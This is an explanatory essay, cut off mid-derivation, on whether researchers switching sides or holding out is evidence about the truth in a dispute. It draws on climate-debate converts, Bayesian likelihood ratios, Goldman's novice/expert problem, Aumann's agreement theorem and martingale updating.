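# Belief change among researchers as evidence about who is right

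## What counts as a change of belief, and what it could be evidence of

Belief change among researchers is a shift in expert opinion on a disputed question, which happens when individual researchers change their minds or when the field's membership changes. People outside a dispute often use it as a clue to the answer. Few of them can check the technical arguments, but they can see who has switched sides, who has refused to, and which way opinion seems to be drifting. A researcher's switch from one side to the other is called a conversion, and a researcher who keeps the old view while others leave it is called a holdout. How much weight either deserves is a question for epistemology and probability theory, and little has been written about it. Bennington (2020), in *On the Epistemic Significance of Expert Conversion*, found a good deal of philosophy about trusting experts but very little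 about what to do when a trusted expert changes sides.

### Twelve converts in the climate dispute

On 15 May 2007 the US Senate voted down a measure on global warming. The same evening Marc Morano, who worked for the Senate's environment committee, posted a list of twelve researchers who had once believed in dangerous man-made warming and no longer did. In *Climate Momentum Shifting*, Morano (2007) presented them as "just the tip of the iceberg" and as proof of a "momentum shift" in climate science. Senator James Inhofe, the committee's senior Republican, cited the list in a Power Magazine op-ed, *Global warming "consensus" continues to melt away*. In an October speech, he predicted that historians would look back on 2007 as the year fears of global warming began to crumble (Senate Environment and Public Works Committee, 2007).

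Some of the twelve people on the list don't fit its title well. Reid Bryson and Zbigniew Jaworowski had worried in the 1970s about cooling. Tad Murty dated his own switch to the early 1990s, so it is weak evidence of a shift in 2007. Hans Labohm is an economist. Morano also gave no count of researchers who had moved the other way or kept their views.

The predicted collapse did not happen, at least according to climate scientists. For *Divergent Perspectives on Expert Disagreement* (2018), Beebe, Baghramian and colleagues asked them in early 2017 how much experts disagreed about climate change, on a scale where 0 meant none, 1 very little and 3 a great deal. The climate scientists' answers averaged 1.2 on one questionnaire and 1.0 on another. Physicists who study cosmic rays averaged 2.0 when asked the same about their own field.

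Converts were just as useful to the other side. In July 2012 the Berkeley physicist Richard Muller announced that in three years he had gone from doubting that global warming existed to believing that humans were almost entirely the cause. Muller (2012), in *The Conversion of a Climate-Change Skeptic*, credited his change of mind to a research effort involving a dozen scientists. Hundreds of climatologists had reached the same conclusion years earlier, as The Christian Science Monitor's *Prominent climate change denier now admits he was wrong* pointed out, and the announcement was news because of who now agreed with them. Strassler (2012), also a physicist, similarly wrote in *Humans, Carbon Dioxide and Climate* that Muller was neither the first convert nor, "by a long shot", the most expert, but that he had been a loud sceptic.

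Audiences respond to this kind of story. Researchers showed more than 650 people in the United States one of three clips from a talk by Mark Lynas, a British environmentalist who had campaigned against genetically modified crops and then came to support them. Both clips in which Lynas described his change of mind persuaded viewers more than a clip in which he only argued for the crops, according to the University of Exeter's *Controversial science critics who turn into believers can sway others, research shows*. This explains why campaigners seek out converts, but it doesn't show whether the viewers were right to be persuaded. The question here is how much a researcher's change of sides raises the probability that the new side is correct.

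### Credence and calibration

Measuring a change of belief requires a finer scale than "believer" and "sceptic". A credence is how probable a person takes a claim to be, from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). On this scale conversion is a matter of degree, as Bennington also treats it, and the labels can mislead. Suppose one researcher's credence in a theory rises from 0.45 to 0.55 and another's falls from 0.95 to 0.60. Onlookers will call the first a convert and the second a holdout, though the second researcher's credence has changed three and a half times as much.

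Sometimes a researcher who appears to have changed their mind may not have. In 2025 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of large language models (the systems behind AI chatbots), listed prominent researchers who had "come around" to his criticisms. The newest name was Rich Sutton, whose 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* had become a favourite of people who wanted to make such models ever larger. But in the line Marcus quotes in *Game over for pure LLMs*, Sutton praises "general purpose methods" that improve with more computing power. Someone could have believed that in 2019 while also doubting language models. Without a dated record of how confident Sutton was in language models in particular, nobody can tell whether he changed his mind or his admirers had misread him.

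Calibration is the match between the probabilities a person states and how often the claims given those probabilities turn out to be true. Suppose two forecasters, Anna and Ben, judge the same 100 claims, 70 of which turn out to be true. Anna gives every claim a probability of 0.7 and is perfectly calibrated. Ben gives every claim 0.9, so he expects 90 to be true and is overconfident by 20 percentage points.

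However, a forecaster can be well calibrated without being informative. In *Beliefs Across Time*, Denain and Steinhardt imagine someone who forecasts on Monday whether it will rain on Friday, and again on Tuesday after watching the weather report. The Monday forecast is always 50 per cent. The Tuesday forecast is 60 per cent in half the weeks and 40 per cent in the rest. If it rains after 60 per cent of the higher forecasts and 40 per cent of the lower ones, the Monday and Tuesday forecasts are equally well calibrated, but only Tuesday's indicate which Fridays are more likely to be wet. Calibration also describes a run of judgements, so one dispute with one outcome can show little about it.

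### Bayes's theorem and the weight of a conversion

Bayes's theorem gives the rule for changing a credence in the light of an observation. It is simplest in terms of odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. For a claim H and an observation E:

odds of H after E = odds of H before E × P(E if H is true) / P(E if H is false)

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the observation is if the claim is true than if it is false. A ratio of 1 means the observation is no evidence either way. The formula can also be used backwards to work out how strong the evidence behind a change of credence must have been if the person followed the rule. The researcher who went from 0.45 to 0.55 needed a ratio of only about 1.5, while the supposed holdout who fell from 0.95 to 0.60 needed one of nearly 13 against the theory.

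For an onlooker, the observation E is the conversion itself, and its strength as evidence depends heavily on how the onlooker heard of it. Imagine a field of 3,000 researchers who all accept a theory. In a given year, 2 per cent of them (about 60) abandon it if it is false, and 0.5 per cent (about 15) abandon it if it is true. An onlooker starts with a credence of 0.10 that the theory is false, which is odds of 1 to 9, then picks one researcher at random and learns that this person abandoned the theory that year. The likelihood ratio is 2 divided by 0.5, or 4, so the odds rise to 4 to 9 and the credence to about 0.31.

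Now suppose a campaigner searches the whole field and publishes the names of twelve converts. The campaigner is almost certain to find twelve if the theory is false, and has about a 0.82 chance of finding them if it is true, assuming that researchers convert independently. The likelihood ratio is about 1.2, so the reader's credence should rise only from 0.10 to 0.12. Twelve converts found by a search are much weaker evidence than one met by chance, because the search would probably have found twelve either way. The rates in this example are invented, and nobody knows the real ones in an actual dispute, but Morano's list clearly belongs with the search. Net flow, meaning conversions in one direction minus conversions in the other over the same period, would be better evidence.

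The same arithmetic applies to holdouts. If researchers would cling to a theory whether or not it was true, their clinging is no evidence for it. Beebe and colleagues asked how important a cause of continuing disagreement it was that some people defend a theory because it is their life's work and they cannot bear to give it up. The cosmic-ray physicists rated this 2.3 on a scale from 0 to 4, a little above "moderately important", and the climate scientists rated it 1.9. These are opinions about colleagues and may be unfair, but they are a reason not to assume that the ratio for a holdout is large.

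### Being right, being calibrated and reasoning well

People who cite converts tend to conflate three claims about the side that is gaining: that it is right on the disputed question, that its members are better calibrated in general, and that they reason better. Anna and Ben show how being right on a question differs from being calibrated. On each of the 70 true claims, Ben's 0.9 was closer to the truth than Anna's 0.7. Someone who saw only one of those claims would have judged Ben the better guide, although Anna was the better guide over all 100. Anna leaned the wrong way on the other 30 claims, which is about how many a calibrated person should expect to get wrong after giving 100 claims a probability of 0.7.

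Good calibration does not require good reasoning either. Someone who copies Anna's numbers inherits her calibration without understanding any of the claims.

A researcher can also reason badly towards a true conclusion. The psychologist Christopher Chabris co-wrote a 1992 article reporting that the right half of the brain matters more than the left for skill at chess. He has since disowned the finding, because he and his co-author analysed the data in many ways and reported the most favourable result. *Putting the Self in Self-Correction* (Rohrer, Tierney and colleagues, 2021) collects thirteen statements, including his, from psychologists who had lost confidence in their own published work. "These claims may be true, but not because of our experiment," Chabris wrote. He withdrew his support for the claim without taking the opposite side, so a tally of converts would not include him.

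The climate scientist Stephen Schneider was wrong about whether the climate would cool or warm but, by his own account, handled the evidence properly. In 1971 he published a calculation that projected cooling, while his later work projected warming. In his contribution to Edge's *What Have You Changed Your Mind About?* (2008), he blamed the error on faulty assumptions and on facts that nobody had yet gathered, and recalled publishing the correction almost at once.

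A conversion also doesn't show that the convert is more reliable than colleagues. If the view Muller had reached by 2012 was right, he had until recently been further from the truth than the climatologists who already held it. Rohrer and colleagues caution against assuming the opposite, that someone willing to admit an error makes more of them, because errors are common throughout the scientific record.

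### Records of belief change

Nobody observes credences directly. What survives is a record of some kind, and each kind has a typical fault.

In a panel survey, the same people respond more than once. This is the best evidence of conversion, but some people drop out between rounds, and those who stay may differ from those who leave. Organizers can also change the membership deliberately. The Kent Clark Center, which polls a panel of prominent economists on public policy, added ten members after two years and had each of them respond to 16 statements that the original panel had already judged. Anyone comparing the panel's averages from before and after the new members joined has to exclude those ten.

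In a repeated cross-section, researchers ask a fresh sample the same questions each time. This shows how views in the field as a whole have shifted, but not whether any individual has changed their mind. PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers, reports both kinds of comparison for surveys of the profession in 2009 and 2020. One comparison covers the people targeted in 2009 who answered again, and the others cover whole departments. PhilPeople also corrects for a problem that affects any repeated survey. If support for one answer falls from 50 to 45 per cent and support for its rival falls from 30 to 25, both seem to have lost ground, but people may only have become more willing to choose "other". PhilPeople therefore compares the change in support for each answer with the average change for all the answers to that question. It calls the difference swing, and in this example both answers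 have a swing of zero.

Most of Morano's list relies on converts' recollections of what they used to believe. Labohm, for instance, wrote in 2006 that he had "started" as a believer. Converts describe their old beliefs after changing their minds, and they often have an interest in making the change look large. The list's best-documented case is the geophysicist Claude Allègre, because Morano could quote what Allègre had written about fossil fuels and rising temperatures twenty years before. Even honest recollection can be unclear about what changed. When Rohrer and colleagues surveyed 316 scientists, 44 per cent reported losing confidence in at least one of their own findings, and another 14 per cent were unsure whether they had. Some of those who were unsure had never been very confident. Others had stopped believing the theory but still believed in the effect, or the reverse.

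Published statements are useful because they carry dates, but they outlast the beliefs behind them. Decades after Schneider's correction, columnists were still quoting the 1971 calculation against him. Most losses of confidence never reach print. In the survey by Rohrer and colleagues, only 17 per cent were on the public record, and 68 per cent of the scientists who had kept quiet said they did not feel sure enough to go public. Rohrer and colleagues stress that the sample was not representative, so the exact figures are unreliable, but the gap between private and public losses of confidence is wide enough to matter.

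Citation counts are the easiest record to gather but the weakest evidence of what researchers believe. Researchers cite work to build on it, to attack it or out of habit, and a count can't fall when they stop believing the work. In April 2020, the thirteen articles whose own authors had lost faith in them had 1,559 citations in total, 740 of them to one article.

### Conversion and turnover

A field's average opinion can also change through turnover, as people enter, leave or die, without anyone changing their mind. For example, 40 of a field's 100 researchers might accept a theory. Over ten years 20 people retire, 4 who accept it and 16 who reject it. Of their 20 replacements, 14 accept it and 6 reject it, so the field now has 40 − 4 + 14 = 50 supporters. Of the 80 people who stayed, the same 36 accept the theory at the start and the end. A repeated cross-section would show support rising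 from 40 to 50 per cent, while a panel survey of the 80 would show 45 per cent both times.

A view's share of support can rise across a field while falling among the same people surveyed over time. Between 2009 and 2020, the share of philosophers who accept a priori knowledge (knowledge that does not rest on experience) rose across comparable departments but fell slightly among those who answered twice. The overall share can also stay the same while many people change their minds. If ten researchers in a field of 100 convert each way, a fifth of the field has changed its mind with no change in the average.

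Turnover has some value as evidence, because newcomers may have seen the newest data without having staked their reputations on the old view. But they may equally have chosen the field because they already liked the theory, or been hired by people who did. A ten-point rise in support for the theory deserves a different likelihood ratio depending on which of these explains it.

The word "momentum" can also obscure a switch from one group of people to another. Live Science's *Momentum Shifts to Skeptics on Global Warming Debate* reported that a policy expert saw "a change in momentum" in the debate after hackers released climate researchers' private e-mails (Climategate), but that the vast majority of climate scientists still regarded the data on warming as solid.

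There are four main views on what an onlooker may conclude from researchers' changes of belief. Some people hold that converts and holdouts are evidence about the disputed question, particularly when a researcher moves against their own interests or earlier commitments. Others hold that an onlooker can judge only the pattern of a person's updating, for example whether their credences form a martingale, a sequence whose expected next value equals its present value. A more sceptical group holds that opinion in a field moves largely for social reasons such as careers, prestige and recruitment, so shifts in opinion are weak evidence about the truth. A fourth group holds that changes of mind settle nothing until the disputed claim, or a forecast that follows from it, has proved true or false.

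## The view that converts and holdouts show where the truth lies

The novice/expert problem in philosophy is how someone who cannot judge a technical question can choose between specialists who answer it differently. *Experts* (Goldman 2001) lists five kinds of evidence that a novice can use: how the experts argue, how many other experts agree with each, their credentials, any interests or biases that might distort their judgement, and how often each was right in the past. Goldman did not offer the list as complete, and it leaves out changes of mind, but most of the case for listening to converts follows from the kinds of evidence it does include.

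### What makes a convert worth hearing

A convert usually knows both sides. Someone who defended a theory for ten years has met the usual objections and knows the standard replies, so an objection that changes their mind is probably stronger than the usual ones. Goldman makes the related point that a novice who can't follow the technical content of a debate may still notice that one expert rebuts everything the other offers and gets no rebuttals in return. This is some evidence that the first expert knows more, though a well-coached speaker can give the same impression.

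Many converts also had an interest in keeping their old view, since changing it may lose them collaborators, funding or the value of their earlier work. Goldman holds that a novice with nothing else to go on should trust an unbiased expert more than a clearly biased one. He cites a study of research reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38 per cent of reports with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5 per cent of those with drug-company sponsors. The companies may have backed better drugs, but a reader still learns little from another company report that finds no problems, and more from one that finds some.

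The risk that converting poses to a researcher's career adds to the evidence only if it deters people with poor reasons more than people with good ones. Suppose that in an ordinary field 10 per cent of a view's opponents adopt it in a year if it is true and 5 per cent if it is false, so that each conversion has a likelihood ratio of 2. If the threat of losing a grant halves both rates, the ratio is still 2. If the threat cuts the rates to 4 and 1 per cent, the ratio rises to 4. Converting can also bring rewards, because campaigners prize converts and a researcher who loses colleagues may gain an audience.

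The most important premise is that researchers move towards the truth more often than away from it. Goldman defines an expert as someone who holds many true beliefs about a subject and has the skill to reach true answers to new questions in it. If researchers are experts in this sense, their changes of mind should tend towards the truth. But this tendency can be hard to see in a count of converts. If 10 per cent of the people on the wrong side of a question switch sides each year, and 5 per cent of those on the right side do, a field of 300 settles at 200 people who are right and 100 who are wrong. About ten people a year then convert in each direction, even though those on the wrong side are twice as likely to switch.

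### Leaders and followers

Goldman was suspicious of head counts for another reason. If a guru's disciples believe whatever the guru believes, a thousand of them are no better evidence than the guru alone. He proved the point with Bayes's theorem. Let X and Y be two experts who both believe a claim H. The likelihood ratio for their joint belief is the product of two fractions:

P(X believes H if H is true) / P(X believes H if H is false)

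× P(Y believes H if X does and H is true) / P(Y believes H if X does and H is false)

If Y is a blind follower, both probabilities in the second fraction are 1, so Y's agreement adds no evidence. The same is true if Y adopts X's opinion 80 per cent of the time, whether or not it is true, because 0.8 divided by 0.8 is also 1. Goldman calls such a person a non-discriminating reflector. Y's agreement counts only if Y is more likely to share X's belief when it is true than when it is false, perhaps because Y ran a separate experiment, or thought of objections that X had missed and found that they failed. A convert who switched after testing the other side's reasons fits the second description well, but one who followed an admired colleague may not.

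The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that a novice could assume experts are independent unless there was evidence otherwise. Goldman rejected this because two people in the same field have very often learned from the same third person. Models of imitation in groups, which belong to the view that opinions change for social reasons, are another reason for caution.

Opinions can be dependent even when nobody defers to anyone else. Barnett, in *Belief Dependence*, imagines one person who judges the sex of chickens from their head movements and millions of others who judge it from their strut. Both methods are right 90 per cent of the time, and nobody misapplies them. When the lone judge calls a bird female and the millions call it male, an onlooker should think the two answers about equally likely, because the millions were bound to agree. Barnett concludes that when an onlooker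 could have predicted with certainty that several people would agree, their agreement counts as only one opinion. Similarly, five researchers who convert after running the same flawed software on the same data provide only one piece of evidence.

In *When Experts Disagree* (2006), David Coady rejects Goldman's principle and gives a qualified defence of siding with the larger number of experts. Alves and Posselt describe his main example in their survey of the dispute, *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*. Some sensible people believe a weather forecaster because they know the forecaster's record. They may be good judges of forecasters even if they are bad at forecasting the weather. Their trust gives a novice some reason to believe the forecast, even though they would have repeated it whether it was right or wrong.

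A follower who is good at picking reliable leaders can add to the evidence from a leader's opinion. Suppose an onlooker thinks a leader is equally likely to be reliable or useless. A reliable leader accepts a claim with probability 0.8 if it is true and 0.2 if it is false, while a useless one accepts it with probability 0.5 either way. The leader's acceptance alone then has a likelihood ratio of 0.65 divided by 0.35, or about 1.9. If the onlooker learns that a colleague who follows reliable leaders 80 per cent of the time and useless ones 20 per cent has also adopted the leader's opinion, the ratio rises to 0.37 divided by 0.13, or about 2.8.

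So Coady is right that a follower can strengthen the case, but however many such colleagues follow, the ratio cannot exceed 4, its value when the onlooker knows the leader is reliable. Two reliable experts who reached the same conclusion independently would give a ratio of 16. The example also satisfies Goldman's formula, because an onlooker who is unsure whether the leader is reliable should expect this colleague to follow more often when the claim is true (57 per cent of the time) than when it is false (37 per cent). A group that follows a respected colleague to the other side therefore counts as one convert, plus some evidence that the colleague is reliable.

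### Five converts and 85 who stayed

People who cite converts usually leave out everyone who had the same opportunity to convert and didn't. Suppose a claim has 90 opponents, and each converts within a year with probability 0.10 if the claim is true and 0.05 if it is false. Five convert that year. If they decided independently, each conversion contributes a likelihood ratio of 2, so the five conversions alone give 2⁵ = 32, which looks like strong evidence for the claim.

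But 85 people stayed, and staying was slightly more probable if the claim was false (0.95) than if it was true (0.90). Each of them barely changes the odds, multiplying them by 0.90/0.95, or about 0.947, but all 85 together multiply them by about 0.01. Combined with the factor of 32 from the converts, this gives a ratio of about 0.32 for the whole record, so it counts against the claim by roughly three to one. An onlooker who began with a credence of 0.50 should end at about 0.24. This is because the onlooker should have expected nine converts if the claim was true and four or five if it was false, and the actual number, five, is much closer to the second prediction.

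| Converts out of 90 | Ratio from the converts | Ratio from those who stayed | Ratio for the whole record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.008 | 0.008 |
| 5 | 32 | 0.010 | 0.32 |
| 6 | 64 | 0.011 | 0.68 |
| 7 | 128 | 0.011 | 1.4 |
| 9 | 512 | 0.013 | 6.4 |

On these rates, the record favours the claim only from the seventh convert onwards.

If one of the five converts was a leader whose decision the other four would have followed either way, the five count roughly as one. The ratio from the converts drops from 32 to 2, and the ratio for the whole record falls to about 0.02, or fifty to one against the claim. But the holdouts may be followers too, and anyone who discounts converts for following a leader has to discount holdouts in the same way. If the 85 holdouts belong to ten laboratories, and everyone in a laboratory does what its head does, they represent ten decisions and multiply the odds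 by 0.58. With five independent converts, the record would then favour the claim by almost nineteen to one.

The answer also depends heavily on how often people convert for bad reasons. If the yearly chance of converting were 0.05 when the claim was true and 0.01 when it was false, the same five converts and 85 holdouts would favour the claim by about 94 to 1. Two onlookers can therefore draw opposite conclusions from the same list of converts, because one thinks researchers in the field rarely switch without good reason and the other thinks they often do.

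### The larger side loses more people

Net flow needs to be corrected for the size of the two sides. If a field has 90 people on side A and 10 on side B, and 10 per cent of each side switches in a year, nine people move to B and one moves to A. B's supporters could truthfully say that their side gained nine converts and lost one, even though members of the two sides were equally likely to switch.

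Dividing the number who left each group by that group's size corrects for this. Here 9 of A's 90 members and 1 of B's 10 switched, which is 10 per cent of each group, so neither side kept its members better. If three people had left B instead of one, B would still have gained nine converts and lost only three, but its members would have been three times as likely to leave as A's.

Equal switching rates can produce a long trend. In this example, B would grow from 10 members to 18 after one year, 24 after two and 30 after three, then more and more slowly towards 50. To an onlooker, this would look like a field gradually accepting B. Growth beyond an even split would be harder to explain this way, since equal rates could not produce it.

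Someone who knew how fast true and false views lose supporters could learn something from A's losses alone, as in the example of the 90 opponents. Hardly anyone knows these rates for a real dispute, so it is natural to compare A's rate of loss with B's. The comparison is rough when B is small. If B has ten people, one more or one fewer departure changes its rate by ten percentage points.

### Aumann's theorem and the case against holdouts

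So far, only the number of holdouts has mattered. A more serious charge is that reasonable people who know each other's opinions cannot keep disagreeing, so a persistent disagreement must be somebody's fault. Its mathematical basis is a theorem from game theory. Aumann (1976) proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* that if two people have the same prior, and their credences in a claim are common knowledge, those credences are equal.

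Both conditions are demanding. A prior is the set of credences a person would have before receiving any information that distinguishes them from other people. Two people have the same prior if they would agree on every probability given the same information. Their credences are common knowledge if each knows the other's credence, each knows that the other knows this, and so on without end. Aumann thought that two people who told each other their credences and trusted each other would meet this condition. The theorem also assumes that both people update by Bayes's theorem and that each understands what kinds of things the other might have observed.

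The proof uses K to stand for everything that is common knowledge between the two people. Given K, the first person might have made any of several observations, but her credence in the claim must be the same after each of them, say 0.7, or it would not be common knowledge. Someone with the same prior who knew only K would therefore also have a credence of 0.7, because an average of 0.7s is 0.7. If the second person's credence is 0.4 after each of his possible observations, then by the same argument someone who knew only K would have a credence of 0.4. The same person can't have both credences, so the two people's credences must be equal.

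Aumann gives an example in which two people know each other's credences and still differ, because those credences aren't common knowledge. There are four equally probable possibilities, numbered 1 to 4, and the disputed claim is true only in 1 and 4. Carla knows only whether the truth is in the pair 1 and 2 or the pair 3 and 4. Emil knows only whether it is 4. The truth is 1. Carla has narrowed it down to 1 or 2, so she gives the claim a probability of 1/2. Emil has narrowed it down to 1, 2 or 3, so he gives it 1/3. Each can work out the other's probability, but Emil cannot be sure that Carla has worked out his.

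If they start telling each other their credences, the difference disappears. Carla announces 1/2. Emil learns nothing from this, because she would have said the same whichever pair she had seen. Emil then announces 1/3, so both now know that 4 is ruled out. Had Carla seen the second pair, she would now know that the truth was 3, and her credence would fall to 0. She repeats 1/2 instead, so Emil can rule out 3 as well, and he moves up to 1/2. Both reasoned perfectly, but only Emil changed his credence, and he did so because Carla kept hers.

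In *We Can't Disagree Forever*, Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982) proved that two people with the same prior and a finite number of possible observations will eventually agree if they take turns announcing their credences and updating, even if they never describe their evidence. For any number n, there is a case in which both people repeat their conflicting credences for n − 1 steps and agree only at the nth. The credence they settle on may also differ from the one they would have reached by pooling their evidence, although such cases are rare.

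In *Are Disagreements Honest?* (2004), the economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson use these results to challenge ordinary disagreement. They point out that most of Aumann's assumptions can be weakened without much effect on his conclusion. If two people are almost sure of each other's honesty, their credences must be almost equal. This holds even if they miscalculate and have all kinds of biases, provided that some part of each of them tries to correct for those biases. Yet real disagreements persist, and people can often predict which way the other person's next statement will differ from their own. Reasonable people with a common prior could not do this, because each would already have taken account of what the other had said.

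The only large gap Cowen and Hanson find in the theorem is that people can have different priors, in particular that they tend to believe, without much evidence, that they reason better than others. In one survey they cite, 94 per cent of university professors thought they were better at their jobs than their average colleague. People also criticise this habit in others, so Cowen and Hanson call typical disagreements dishonest. They mean that the people involved break a standard they hold others to, not that they are lying.

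Even if this is right, it does not show that the holdout is the one at fault. If Carla and Emil still disagreed after a week, an onlooker who knew that they shared a prior could conclude that at least one of them was mishandling the other's opinion, but could not tell which. Cowen and Hanson similarly conclude that their own readers have little reason to be confident of being the exception.

### When it is reasonable not to move

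Aumann doubted that people always share a prior. The economist John Harsanyi had argued that people with exactly the same information have no rational basis for different probabilities. Aumann remarked that his theorem might be evidence against that view, since people who respect each other still disagree "heartily". He added that systematic biases could also explain such disagreement.

A researcher who updates carefully can look like a holdout if they started with a low prior. Suppose two researchers see a result that is ten times as probable if a theory is true as if it is false. The first began with a credence of 0.50 in the theory and ends at 0.91. The second began at 0.02 and ends at 0.17. Both applied Bayes's theorem correctly and gave the result the same weight, but onlookers will say the result convinced the first researcher and left the second unmoved.

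Cowen and Hanson would ask where the 0.50 and the 0.02 came from. If an accident of upbringing, or of which supervisor had a vacancy, could just as easily have given each researcher the other's starting point, neither has a good reason to keep their own. This objection is strong when the difference is arbitrary, but in research the difference often isn't arbitrary, because what looks like a prior may be a summary of earlier experience. A chemist who has seen a dozen similar results turn out to be wrong has evidence that a newcomer lacks, even if neither could write it down.

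Specialists tend to attribute lasting disagreement more to differences in assumptions and data than to stubbornness. In the survey by Beebe and colleagues, the cosmic-ray physicists rated the importance of different starting points and prior assumptions at 2.9 out of 4, attention to different kinds of data at 2.5, and stubbornness or closed-mindedness at 1.4. The climate scientists rated the same causes at 2.6, 2.6 and 1.7. Researchers have an interest in preferring the more flattering causes, but the differences are large, especially among the physicists.

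Announcing credences is also a slow way to share evidence. In another of Aumann's examples, two people start out thinking every possible rate of heads for a coin is equally likely. Each tosses it privately, then states the probability of heads on the next toss. One says 2/3 and the other says 1/3. If each knows that the other tossed the coin once, they can infer one head and one tail and agree on 1/2. If neither knows how many tosses the other has made, 2/3 might reflect a single head or three heads in four tosses, and a person who has tossed the coin many times has some reason to stay close to their own figure. Researchers who hear only that a colleague "isn't convinced" usually don't know how much evidence the colleague has either.

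Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, the economists who had proved that disagreement must end, later showed how little an onlooker can infer from watching a disagreement. *Rational Dialogues* (2023) proves that any finite exchange of credences could come from two perfectly rational people with a common prior, provided that whenever one declares a claim certainly true or certainly false, the other agrees at once. In one example, an expert says 3/4 every time while the listener answers 1/4, 1/4 again, and finally 3/4. Someone who left after the second answer would have seen two people repeating themselves, although the expert was better informed and the listener was about to agree. The proof works by constructing suitable background information for each exchange, so it shows that a stubborn-looking dialogue can be rational, not that most are.

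The philosopher Thomas Kelly defends standing firm in a disagreement even when both people have the same evidence. Philosophers call this the steadfast view. As Barnett describes it, people who have responded correctly to the shared evidence should not revise their beliefs because somebody else has responded to it differently. On the opposing view, called conciliatory, people should move towards the opinion of an equally competent colleague who disagrees with them.

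The view's appeal is clearest when one person has made a mistake. Suppose the data support a credence of 0.2 in a hypothesis. One researcher reads them correctly and arrives at 0.2, while an equally able colleague misreads them and arrives at 0.8. If both split the difference, they end at 0.5, and the researcher who was right now has a worse credence. They would also have ended at 0.5 if the data had supported 0.8, so the data would have had no effect on where they ended. Kelly answers that a colleague's opinion is one more piece of evidence, to be weighed together with the data rather than in place of them.

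Conciliatory philosophers reply that the researcher who misread the data feels just as sure as the one who read them correctly. This is a serious difficulty for the two researchers. An onlooker who cannot read the data has only their two opinions to go on, and if the researchers are equally able, neither opinion deserves more weight. Kelly's argument establishes that some holdouts are entirely reasonable, but a novice cannot use it to tell which ones.

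It also matters whether the dissenter is as well informed as other experts. In the survey by Beebe and colleagues, climate scientists leaned slightly against the statement that disagreement from equally well-informed experts sometimes made them less confident (an average of 3.6 on a scale from 1 to 7). They were also more inclined than the cosmic-ray physicists to doubt that experts who reject the dominant view are as well informed as their colleagues. Beebe and colleagues attribute this partly to the number of pundits who pass themselves off as climate experts. A researcher who has met many such pundits may reasonably discount the next dissenter, but will be slow to notice when a dissenter is a real expert.

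### A weak argument or a closed mind

When someone hears an argument and does not change their mind, the argument may be weak, or the listener may be unwilling to accept a strong one. The same ambiguity affects experiments in which people with opposing views on the risks of artificial intelligence try to persuade each other.

Suppose an onlooker thinks an argument is equally likely to be strong or weak and, independently, that the listener is equally likely to be open-minded or closed-minded. An open-minded listener changes their view with probability 0.8 after a strong argument and 0.1 after a weak one. A closed-minded listener never does. If the listener doesn't change their view, the onlooker should lower their credence that the argument is strong from 0.50 to 0.39 and raise their credence that the listener is closed-minded from 0.50 to 0.65. The refusal is mild evidence both that the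 argument is weak and that the listener is closed-minded, but it can't show which of these explains it.

An onlooker could tell whether a listener refused because the argument was weak or because their mind was closed by looking at how the same listener responds to a different argument, one whose strength the onlooker can establish without taking sides in the dispute. If the listener has a record of changing their mind for good arguments, and the onlooker is now sure that their mind is open, the onlooker's credence that the disputed argument is strong drops to 0.18. If the record shows that nothing changes the listener's mind, the credence returns to 0.50, because the refusal is not evidence about the argument.

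A fair comparison should involve evidence against the listener's own position, because even a closed-minded person accepts welcome news. Goldman suggests that a novice might find suitable cases among claims that only specialists can judge at first but anyone can check later. Today it takes technical knowledge to judge whether there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on that date anyone standing in the street there will be able to check. Some past questions have already become plain to everyone in this way, and an onlooker can look up how long a particular holdout took to accept the answer.

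Other listeners' responses are also evidence. If an argument has persuaded several people who judged it independently and are known for changing their minds only with good reason, a holdout starts to look closed-minded. If it has persuaded none of them, the argument is probably weak.

Cowen and Hanson list further signs of self-deception, including self-interest, strong emotion, an inability to give supporting arguments and an unwillingness to consider opposing ones. They warn that people will pick whichever signs count against their opponents. An onlooker can guard against this by deciding which sign to look for on both sides before finding out who shows it.

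## The view that only the pattern of updating can be judged

An onlooker who can't follow the arguments in a dispute can still look at how a person's credences change over time. Some sequences of credences make no sense whatever the truth is. On this view, an onlooker should check only whether converts and holdouts changed their credences as a coherent person would, meaning someone whose credences obey the rules of probability and who updates by Bayes's theorem. The onlooker should not ask whether they are right.

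### Why coherent credences form a martingale

Suppose a geologist, Dana, has a credence of 0.20 in a hypothesis and is waiting for a test that gives the right answer 80 per cent of the time. A positive result would raise her credence to 0.50, and a negative one would lower it to about 0.059. She gives a positive result a probability of 0.32, which is 0.20 × 0.80 for the case where the hypothesis is true plus 0.80 × 0.20 for the case where it is false. The rules of probability require that

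P(H) = P(positive) × P(H if positive) + P(negative) × P(H if negative)

With Dana's numbers, this is 0.20 = 0.32 × 0.50 + 0.68 × 0.059. The right-hand side is the average of the credences she might have after the test, weighted by the probability she gives each result, and it must equal her current credence. The same holds for each later test, so her expected credence at any later date equals her current one. This makes the sequence of her credences a martingale. Dorst notes in *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian* that philosophers call the requirement the reflection principle.

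Denain and Steinhardt show why a forecaster's updates should not be predictable. If a forecaster says every Monday that Friday has an 80 per cent chance of rain, and every Tuesday that it has a 20 per cent chance, the Monday and Tuesday forecasts cannot both be calibrated, because it would have to rain on 80 per cent of Fridays and also on 20 per cent of them. An onlooker can therefore tell that something is wrong with the forecasts without knowing whether it rained on any Friday.

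The average depends on Dana's own probabilities. A colleague who already knew that the hypothesis was true would give a positive result a probability of 0.80 and expect Dana's credence to rise to about 0.41 on average. Historians who know how a dispute ended will therefore tend to find that even careful people drifted towards the answer, which does not show that they were slow to change their minds.

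### Movement and uncertainty reduction

In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, the economists Augenblick and Rabin (2019) used the martingale property to build a test that compares how much a person's credence moves with how much surer the person becomes. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in the credence. Uncertainty is p(1 − p), where p is the credence, so it is highest (0.25) at a credence of 0.5 and zero at 0 and 1. Uncertainty reduction is the fall in uncertainty between two dates, and it is negative if the person has become less sure. They proved that a coherent person's expected movement equals their expected uncertainty reduction over any period.

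The proof is short. Suppose a credence changes from p to q. The movement is (q − p)² and the uncertainty reduction is p(1 − p) − q(1 − q). The difference between them simplifies:

(q − p)² − [p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)] = (2p − 1)(p − q)

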